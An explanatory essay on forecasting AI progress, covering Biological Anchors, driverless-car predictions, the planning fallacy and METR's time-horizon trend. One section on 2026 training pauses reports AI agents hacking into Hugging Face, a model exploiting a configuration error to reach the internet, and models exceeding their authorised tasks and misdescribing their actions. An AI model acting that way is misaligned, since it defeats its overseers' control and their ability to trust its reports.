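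Chip supply may be the tighter limit. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply doubles every year. A run that used 1% of the supply would need all of it within seven years. The leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so their compute can grow faster than the world total while they take a larger share. Epoch AI expects this to stop being possible within a few years unless chip production speeds up, though it also says on its dashboard that current trends are set to continue to 2030.

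### How Biological Anchors reaches a date

Cotra's report, usually called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, forecasts *transformative AI*, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation has three steps.

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Project how much compute a developer could afford in each later year, from spending and chip prices, and reduce the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
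3. Find the year in which the affordable amount passes the requirement.

Nobody knew how much computation training would require, so Cotra based her guesses on biology. Epoch AI lists six of these anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The highest is all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Another is based on the human genome. For the remaining three, Cotra assumed that the AI system would need about as much processing power as a brain, then estimated the training it would need from how neural networks had scaled so far.

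These last three differ in their *effective horizon*, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a long project may have to wait months, and every wait uses more compute. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

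Cotra weighted the six anchors and gave a further 10% weight to the possibility that all of them were too low. This produced a probability for each year rather than a single date. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the 2020 results as about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

### A growth rate from six image classifiers

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that most of its premises had held up. AI had improved fairly smoothly, mainly through more compute, and spending and chip prices had gone roughly as Cotra expected. But he no longer considered the 2050s a plausible date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do about any intellectual work a person can).

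Alexander took the explanation from a 2025 scorecard by John Crox, which used data that Epoch AI had collected after 2020. In Alexander's summary, the model projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the later estimate was 10.7-fold. The later estimate combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. (The first 3.6 includes algorithms and the second does not; the match is a coincidence.) The model had allowed only about 30% a year for algorithms, which leaves physical compute growing about 2.8-fold. It underestimated growth in physical compute partly because it ignored the possibility that developers would lengthen their training runs. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between the two figures for effective compute.

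Cotra based her rate mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative system, which might also need advances on several problems at once.

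Alexander objects to the choice of target, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, while developers of leading AI systems were working on hard ones. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones.

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. In a simplified calculation with a constant yearly growth factor *g*, crossing that distance takes 12/log₁₀(*g*) years, so the forecast depends on the assumed growth rate.

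| Growth in physical compute | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute | Years to cross 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (model) | 1.3 (model) | 3.6 | 22 |
| 2.8 (model) | 1.7 (the 2020 study, unadjusted) | 4.8 | 18 |
| 2.8 (model) | 3.0 (later estimate) | 8.4 | 13 |
| 3.6 (later estimate) | 3.0 (later estimate) | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the first row ends in 2042 and the last in 2032. The 2042 date is earlier than Cotra's median because her model lets growth change over time, for instance by limiting how far algorithms can improve, and spreads the requirement over a wide range. The table shows how sensitive the date is but does not reproduce her forecast.

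Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for about four years of the error in this calculation. The study's rate accounts for more, because the crossing would still have taken 18 years instead of 12 if she had used that rate unchanged.

An equally large error in the computing requirement changes the forecast much less. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, a requirement set ten times too high delays the date it is reached by 1.8 years. This is why Alexander thinks the much-mocked biological guesses were not the main problem. He reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly have changed the model's estimates.

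### What Crox changed

Tom Davidson had already extended the model in 2023 to include feedback, in which AI systems that automate part of research speed up later research. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Alexander's blog, reports his prediction that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. His central estimate is that this takes 10,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grew at a steady 3.6-fold a year, this would take seven years, so feedback more than halves the time. Alexander credits this change with moving the median from 2053 to 2043. However, Davidson also set the growth rate too low, and adding feedback did not correct that.

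Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, starting from a forecast that the economy would be fully automated in 2040. He updated the growth rates with Epoch AI's numbers, which alone moved the date to late 2034. He also cut the compute required for full automation from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms, which alone moved the date to 2032. He based this cut on an estimate that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a number he admitted was hard to ground in evidence. The two changes together gave late 2028. Alexander mentions only the Epoch AI numbers when he reports that Crox got AGI in 2030. That date is the mean across Crox's scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2035.

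So the growth rate explains about half of the revision. The other half comes from a new guess at the requirement, a quantity Alexander considers secondary. An error of nearly four orders of magnitude in the requirement shifts the forecast by years, even if an error of one order of magnitude does not.

Even the size of the growth error depends on how growth is calculated. Crox puts the original rate at about 2.5-fold a year and the updated rate at about 12-fold, rather than 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold. Epoch AI's current figure for growth in physical compute is fivefold a year, which would give 15-fold with the same algorithmic gain.

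The algorithmic gain is the least certain part because it is measured against the computing power an older algorithm would have needed for the same result, and that depends on the result chosen. A method may also save far more at one scale than at another, in which case no single multiplier describes it. If the true gain is twofold a year instead of threefold, the crossing in the last row of the table takes 14 years. If it is fivefold, the crossing takes less than ten. A current forecast that treats "threefold a year" as a settled constant repeats Cotra's mistake.

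### Two early objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method when the report came out. Alexander describes two of his arguments. One is that combining quantities nobody understands cannot produce a good estimate. The computation in a brain or in evolution may have no bearing on how engineers will build AI, and a new kind of system might not fit into the model as a smooth gain in efficiency. In 1900 nobody could build an aeroplane at any price, so no rate of cost reduction from that year would have been informative.

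The other argument is that there may be several routes to success. If existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, the many capable people looking for better ones might well find them first. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of success by 2050, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. This is the opposite of the best-case assumption, where each extra step lowers the odds. A forecaster who models only one route will tend to give dates that are too late.

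Alexander accepts the second argument but notes that events did not go as Yudkowsky expected. Existing methods improved faster than Cotra's model allowed, and no replacement for deep learning had appeared by 2026.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as Moore's law describes, so any requirement would eventually be met. Alexander doesn't find this convincing, because the model still had to work out when. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing a weakness in the forecast of algorithmic progress, which was based on one paper about image classifiers. Cotra had acknowledged this, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had spent less time on this forecast than on any of the model's other three main components, and it turned out to be the largest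 error.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made a related criticism. He thought the model was overconfident because it treated important inputs, including the rate of algorithmic progress, as single fixed values rather than ranges. Cotra let readers vary the inputs, but her own results gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Most of the model's uncertainty was about the requirement, where a tenfold error changed the forecast by a year or two. Little of it was about growth, although a threefold error there changed the forecast by ten years.

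### Was the model nearly right?

Alexander defends Bio Anchors in part. He argues that its structure must have captured something real if correcting two inputs, or even one, makes the 2020 forecast look perceptive six years later. Such corrections are possible only because the forecast was built on a model.

Readers of Alexander's review raised several objections. One was that forecasts should be judged by their results, and that by this standard Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue, which had no equations, did better than Cotra's 169-page report. Another was that averaging helps when several reasonable methods estimate the same thing with different errors, but does not fix an absurd estimate. The evolution anchor, which mostly counts computation done by nematode worms, looked absurd to these readers. A very high guess and a very low one may happen to cancel out, but that is no evidence for the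 method that produced them. Alexander himself allows that the anchors may have worked by luck.

When a back-of-the-envelope estimate multiplies five quantities, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the typical overall error is a factor of 4.7, which is often tolerable. But an error in a growth rate compounds every year. If a forecast uses a yearly growth factor of 3.6 when it should have used 10.7, it will be three times too low after one year and nearly 500,000 times too low after twelve.

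Some critics also thought that a new paradigm may have arrived. Reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Cotra's calculation did not include compute at the time of use, so this looks rather like the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had in mind. Others replied that the extra computation soon becomes expensive and adds little compared with the many orders of magnitude in training. Alexander agrees with them, calling the change real but too small to explain the error in Cotra's model. Whether reasoning models are a new paradigm depends on how large a change has to be to count as one, which Yudkowsky did not specify in his objection.

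A more uncomfortable suggestion, which can't now be tested, was that social pressure had shaped the forecast. If the rate of algorithmic progress had come out higher, Cotra might have changed some other input to keep the date respectable. Alexander answered that she had little room to choose, since the 2020 study was almost the only one available. She did have little choice of study, but her downward adjustment was a matter of judgement.

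Transformative AI has not arrived, so none of these verdicts can compare a forecast with the actual date. Alexander instead compares Cotra's 2050 with other people's current forecasts, which he places between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Only the forecast growth in inputs can be checked against a record, and the algorithmic part of that record is an estimate.

### The same test for both

Cotra's model can be compared with a purely naive forecast by how fast each has effective compute growing. In 2020 someone could have multiplied OpenAI's 11.5-fold annual growth in compute by the 1.7-fold annual gain in the image-classifier study, without adjusting either number. That gives growth of about 20-fold a year, which covers the twelve orders of magnitude in nine years. Cotra's inputs gave 3.6-fold and 22 years, and the later estimate is 10.7-fold and 12 years. The naive growth rate is therefore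 1.8 times the later estimate, and Cotra's is a third of it.

The naive forecast is more accurate here partly because its two errors offset each other. Compute grew much more slowly than OpenAI's trend line, and algorithms improved faster than the study implied. The forecast would also have failed the budget check, since its compute trend requires a training run costing as much as US GDP by 2026. Its smaller error is therefore weak evidence for naive extrapolation. Still, the comparison shows that careful reasoning about causes did not make the structural model more accurate on this quantity.

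The errors in the two underlying rates were almost the same size. OpenAI's trend line had compute growing 2.3 times as fast per year as it later did, and Cotra's model had algorithms improving 2.3 times too slowly. Each rate was based on a handful of systems over five to seven years. OpenAI's trend didn't continue because it had depended on spending growing from almost nothing. Cotra's rate was too low because it was based on the compute needed for six classifiers to reach an old goal, while developers were pursuing new ones.

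In 2018, a budget check using public figures could have exposed the first mistake. No equivalent check existed for algorithms, but there were signs that their rate of improvement was very uncertain. In the other evidence Cotra considered, the computation needed for a task halved every 13 to 36 months, a gain of 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year. Lohn and Musser, citing the same Hernandez and Brown study, note that some areas of AI had improved almost as fast as compute for short periods, which would be around tenfold a year. Combined with the model's growth in physical compute, a gain of 1.3-fold a year gives a crossing time of 22 years, and a tenfold gain gives 8. Few people would have expected a tenfold gain to last, but a forecast that gave the faster rates some weight would have put much more probability on the early 2030s.

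## Driverless cars and the best-case assumption

Much of the error in Cotra's forecast came from a growth rate, but people who forecast driverless cars mostly made a different mistake. They had seen working prototypes, assumed the remaining steps would go well, and named years that have mostly passed.

### The dates and the roads

When Google announced its self-driving car project in October 2010, its cars had already covered 140,000 miles on public roads, each with a safety driver who took over when necessary. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Chris Urmson, who led it for several years, was among those hoping for rapid progress. He had said he wanted to make sure his 11-year-old son never needed a driving licence, which gave him five years, according to an essay in The Verge, *Teaching my kids never to drive* (2016).

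| Who and when | Forecast | On the road at the date named |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will use the cars within five years | 2017: Waymo drives invited families around suburbs of Phoenix and starts tests with nobody at the wheel |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His son will not need a licence at 16 | 2020: Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in those suburbs |
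| Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without a steering wheel in 2021 | 2021: Ford's partner Argo AI still uses safety drivers, and closes a year later |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 new Jaguars in two years, enough for a million trips a day | 2022: Waymo runs a few hundred cars in Phoenix and San Francisco |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2020: none (a small service starts in 2025, with an employee in each car) |

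These forecasts aren't a fair sample, because people remember the boldest ones. Urmson was also describing a goal, and a company looking for investors has reasons to announce an early date whether or not its engineers believe it. The size of the delay also depends on what counts as success. Brin's "ordinary people" could hail a driverless car in a few suburbs eight years after he spoke, but it took nearly twelve years before anyone in San Francisco could.

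Waymo was serving the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. In late October the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives state figures of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove there were without a passenger. The service is growing, but its daily rides in California are still only about a twentieth of the million trips a day Waymo had imagined for its Jaguars.

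### A $500 bet

In November 2010 the journalist Ryan Avent argued that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because driverless cars would be ready by her sixteenth birthday in 2026. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who had written about the technology, bet him $500 that they would not be. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) sets out the terms. Avent would win if someone with no licence could legally get into a car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap, and wake up there three to four hours later. The car had to be generally available to buy or hire, which ruled out prototypes and limited trials, and nobody could help guide it, on board or remotely.

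The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By then people without licences were riding in driverless taxis in several American cities, but no company offered the trip from Washington to Philadelphia. A commenter on the original post had guessed that the route might decide the bet.

Lee gave four reasons for his scepticism in 2010:

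1. The cars could not yet cope with fog, ice or unusual situations without a human.
2. Getting from a prototype to a product nearly always takes longer than people expect.
3. After a crash, a jury would award far more against a carmaker than against an ordinary driver.
4. Regulators would fear the blame for approving a car that killed someone more than the blame for delay.

He added that 16 years might be enough to solve either the technical or the legal problem, but that people would have to tackle them "in sequence, not in parallel". He thought lawmakers would not start serious work until the cars had safety records close to those of human drivers.

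The first two reasons have held up best. The legal problem was less of an obstacle than Lee expected, at least in some states. Nevada passed a law on self-driving cars in 2011 and California in 2012, years before any company could offer rides without a safety driver. Lee won the bet, but he was about ten years too pessimistic in doubting that consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s. Waymo opened its first public service in 2020.

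A similar bet, for $10,000, is still open between the programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack. Atwood describes it in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. Carmack wins if cars that meet the industry's "level 5" standard are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. A level 5 car does all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo's cars operate only within set areas, so Atwood could win even if robotaxis are common by then.

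### Best case, realistic, worst case

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take the *planning fallacy*, a term Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the best-known test of it, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, in 1994. They asked 37 students finishing honours theses when they realistically expected to submit, when they would submit if everything went as well as it possibly could, and when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

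| | Average time | Students who finished within their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Realistic | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Worst case | 48.6 days | 49% |
| Actual | 55.5 days | |

The students' realistic estimates were only about a week longer than their best-case ones. On average, the theses took three weeks longer than the realistic estimates and a week longer than the worst-case ones. The students allowed too little time even after considering, at the researchers' request, that things might go wrong.

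In further experiments the researchers asked people to think aloud while predicting. Most described a plan for the task ahead and seldom mentioned how long similar tasks had taken them before. When they explained earlier delays, they tended to blame one-off events, such as a broken computer, which gave them no reason to expect a delay next time. People who predicted someone else's finishing time overestimated it.

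A thesis is a small project that one person mostly controls, whereas a car company's schedule also depends on regulators, suppliers and the weather. The study therefore supports the mechanism but does not show how much to adjust a car company's forecast.

### Ten steps at 90%

A forecaster can also be too optimistic without misjudging any single step. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of going to plan, as in the earlier example, the chance that all ten do is only about 35% (0.9^10).

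| Chance for each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

A project with ten steps that must all succeed needs about a 93% chance on each step to have even odds overall. Few people can judge whether a step's chance is 90% or 93%, but at 90% the project's overall chance falls to 35%.

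A missed step usually means a delay rather than failure. Suppose each of the ten steps again has a 90% chance of going well, in which case it takes one month, and otherwise takes six. Each must finish before the next begins. A planner who adds up the most likely time for each step gets ten months. The average total is 15 months, and about one project in four takes 20 months or more.

If all ten steps can run at the same time, the chance that nothing is late is still 35%, but several delays hold up the project no longer than one would, so it takes either one month or six. This is why it mattered whether lawmakers would wait for the engineers, as Lee expected. Working on the legal and technical problems at the same time doesn't make either easier, but it stops their delays from adding up.

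### Reference-class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to stop asking how the project at hand will unfold and to look at how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this into a procedure called *reference-class forecasting*:

1. Find a group of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Compare what their planners forecast with what happened, and record the whole spread of errors as well as the average.
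3. Place the new project within that spread, and move it only if there is good evidence that it differs from the others.

Flyvbjerg applied this to transport in guidance for the British government in 2004. For a railway, planners had to add 40% to their cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. A line estimated at £100 million would therefore need a budget of £157 million for an 80% chance. Planners could make this adjustment without identifying which tunnel or contract would cause an overrun.

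There is some evidence that reference-class forecasting works. In one of Buehler, Griffin and Ross's experiments, the optimistic bias disappeared when people had to connect their past experience with their prediction, but not when they only recalled the past. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference-class forecasts for real projects with computer simulations of the schedule and with projections from a project's progress so far. The reference-class forecasts were the most accurate for both cost and time. Farmer and Lafond's pooled errors for 53 technologies, described earlier, are also a reference class, and they predicted the size of later errors fairly well.

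All of these tests had similar cases to draw on, but in 2012 nobody had a set of finished driverless-car programmes. The students' theses took 1.6 times as long as they had realistically expected. Multiplying Brin's five years by 1.6 gives, by coincidence, 2020, the year Waymo opened to the public. Theses have nothing to do with cars, and a stricter definition of success would give a multiple of 2.4. A forecaster who is free to choose any reference class can find one to support almost any date. Lee's remark about prototypes used the idea more sensibly, but it gave only the direction of the error.

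### When multiplying gives too low a chance

The 35% figure is for a single route. Yudkowsky's objection to Biological Anchors applies when there are several. If two independent routes each have a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%, and with three routes it is 72%.

The driverless car industry had several routes to success, so a forecast that *some* company would succeed needed much less luck than a forecast about a named one. In October 2023 another driver's car knocked a pedestrian under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and the robotaxi dragged the victim 20 feet. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes the settlement of roughly $10 million that followed, a fine from California regulators who found that Cruise had not been fully truthful, and GM's decision to close the company in December 2024.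 Argo AI had already closed. Anyone who had bet on either company would have lost, but Waymo kept expanding.

Steps can also succeed or fail together. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be favourable, giving each step a 99% chance of success, or difficult, giving each step an 81% chance. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is 51%, compared with 35% if the steps were independent. Having several routes to success also helps less when they can fail together, as when one bad accident makes regulators stricter with every company.

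Forecasters who list obstacles can miss these links. In August 2015, Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that make the fifth easier, so the later chances should have been higher than 50%. Splitting the campaign into twelve stages at 50% would have lowered the answer to 0.02% without adding any information about Trump. Lee's separate allowances for liability and for regulators may have double-counted some risk in the same way, since both depend on how the public reacts to crashes.

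Forecasters can check the product of their step probabilities against a direct estimate of the overall probability, preferably from a reference class. If ten apparently reasonable steps give 2% but similar projects succeed a third of the time, the steps probably overlap or the forecaster has missed another route to success.

### As fast as technically feasible

Many AI forecasts hold only if developers move as fast as the technology allows, and some scenarios explicitly assume that nobody slows down. This matters less for trend extrapolations than for forecasts built step by step, because past data already reflect failed training runs and late chips. Extending the trend therefore allows for about as much delay as before. But past data contain little information about how often a leading developer will choose to stop.

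Several such decisions came in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to research, though OpenAI also stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

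A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

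Anthropic, a rival developer, paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after similar incidents. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), describes the delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

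A single six-week delay barely shows on a long chart. When training compute is growing fivefold a year, six weeks of growth multiplies it by only 1.2, which is well within the error of most outside estimates of a training run's compute. Regular pauses would matter much more. If growth stopped for six weeks in every half year and developers never caught up, the yearly factor would fall from 5 to about 3.4. After three years, compute would have grown 41-fold instead of 125-fold. That probably overstates the effect, because companies keep building data centres and improving algorithms during a pause.

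The several-routes argument applies here too. The trend in the best available model slows only if all the leading developers slow down, or if the leader stops for long enough that further progress depends on its rivals. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work within weeks of each other, for related reasons, so a forecaster should not treat their pauses as independent.

Some of the new safeguards will also outlast the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At fivefold annual growth, that is a one-time delay of about six weeks for that work. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones, though UNN notes that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. Because this wait recurs with every new model, it would lower the growth rate in any forecast where AI systems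 speed up the development of their successors.

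## The METR time-horizon trend

The best-known trend line for AI capabilities, as opposed to inputs such as training compute, is METR's series of time horizons, which starts with GPT-2 (2019). METR published the method in March 2025, so there are now later measurements to compare with the line.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked in three steps.

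1. They timed people. The 170 tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from spotting the shell script among four file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours), and a few take longer still. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average taken on a logarithmic scale. For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the length themselves.
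2. They ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = β(log *h* − log *t*). Here *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *x* is zero and the chance is 50%.
3. They plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

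Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. The curve then predicts an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task, 35% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. These numbers are invented but typical, since the 80% horizons in the paper are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The 50% and 80% horizons grow at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that if models can do a task with 50% success today, models about 14 months later should be able to do it with 80% success.

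The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, and the model usually finishes much faster. The model's odds of success are about even across tasks of that length, but they vary from task to task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

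GPT-2 has a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has one of 110 minutes. On the fitted trend, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon together but barely change the slope. They also tried a straight line on a linear scale and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date, but both fit the data much worse. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

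### A working month by 2029

Kwa and colleagues extend the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They call this a naive extrapolation and warn that real forecasts will have larger errors. The interval reflects noise in the tasks, runs and choice of models, but not future changes in the trend or doubt about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they consider the larger uncertainties.

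METR's researchers expected training on long tasks, and eventually the automation of AI research, to speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it down. Growth since 2024 also looked faster to them. Extrapolating only from that period would move the projected date for a one-month horizon forward to 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in a trend fitted to only seven models.

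An error in the level of the trend line matters less than an error in its slope, as with the computing requirement in Biological Anchors. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would be 3.3 doublings later, or less than two years at 207 days per doubling. But if the doubling time were 100 days instead of 207, the roughly seven doublings from an hour to a month would take two years instead of a little over four.

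### The line after one year

METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes. The table extends the trend from there, using the 207-day doubling time. The first four measurements come from METR (2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | Forecast, hours | Measured, hours | 95% interval |
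|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

Every measurement is above the forecast, and the last is nearly four times as high. At 207 days per doubling, the line would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027. A no-change forecast would have been far less accurate, since it would have stayed at one hour.

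The five misses are not independent evidence, because all the models took the same test. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. A line that starts at 106 minutes reaches 5.6 hours by February 2026, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

METR also revised its method between the two sets of figures. The 207-day line comes from the original test of 170 tasks, while the measurements in the table come from a version with 228. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could score points without doing the task. It also moved to different testing software, which made little difference. On the new test GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The line gets steeper as a result,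 because the older models fell and the newer ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate this correction. It is too small to bring GPT-5 or Opus 4.5 back to the trend line, since their estimates would have to fall by about half.

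### Three windows, three doubling times

METR published doubling times for three periods along with the new test. The table applies each one, and the original doubling time of 207 days, to a starting point of 60 minutes in February 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for February 2026 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original paper | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 3.2 hours | May 2029 |
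| Since 2019, revised | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.4 hours | February 2029 |
| Since 2023, revised | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 6.2 hours | October 2027 |
| Since 2024, revised | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 hours | December 2026 |

(The 196-day figure uses old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.)

The 89-day line comes closest to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, but METR calculated it in January 2026 from models up to Opus 4.5, so the fit already included nearly all of the year in question. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, whereas the 131-day figure has one of 107 to 161 days.

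Starting from Opus 4.5 instead gives a test without hindsight, but it covers only the 73 days until Opus 4.6 came out. A 207-day doubling time gives a horizon of 6.8 hours for Opus 4.6, and an 89-day doubling time gives 9.4 hours. The measured interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contains both, so the result is consistent with either doubling time.

A forecaster who chose a shorter window would have done better in this case. Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024, which leads to a forecast time horizon of 5.4 hours for February 2026. But the recent trend is not always more reliable. OpenAI's 2018 trend line for training compute was also based on recent data, and it stopped holding almost immediately. A shorter window picks up a real change sooner, but its slope depends on a handful of models.

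The slope also depends on who estimates the task lengths. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems from public software projects, the doubling time was only about 70 days. The people who estimated the length of those problems assumed an engineer who already knew the code. Their estimates for the easiest tasks are therefore too short compared with METR's timings, which lowers the horizons of weak models in particular and steepens the line.

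A tenfold rise in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of their length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found it close to METR's assumption except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

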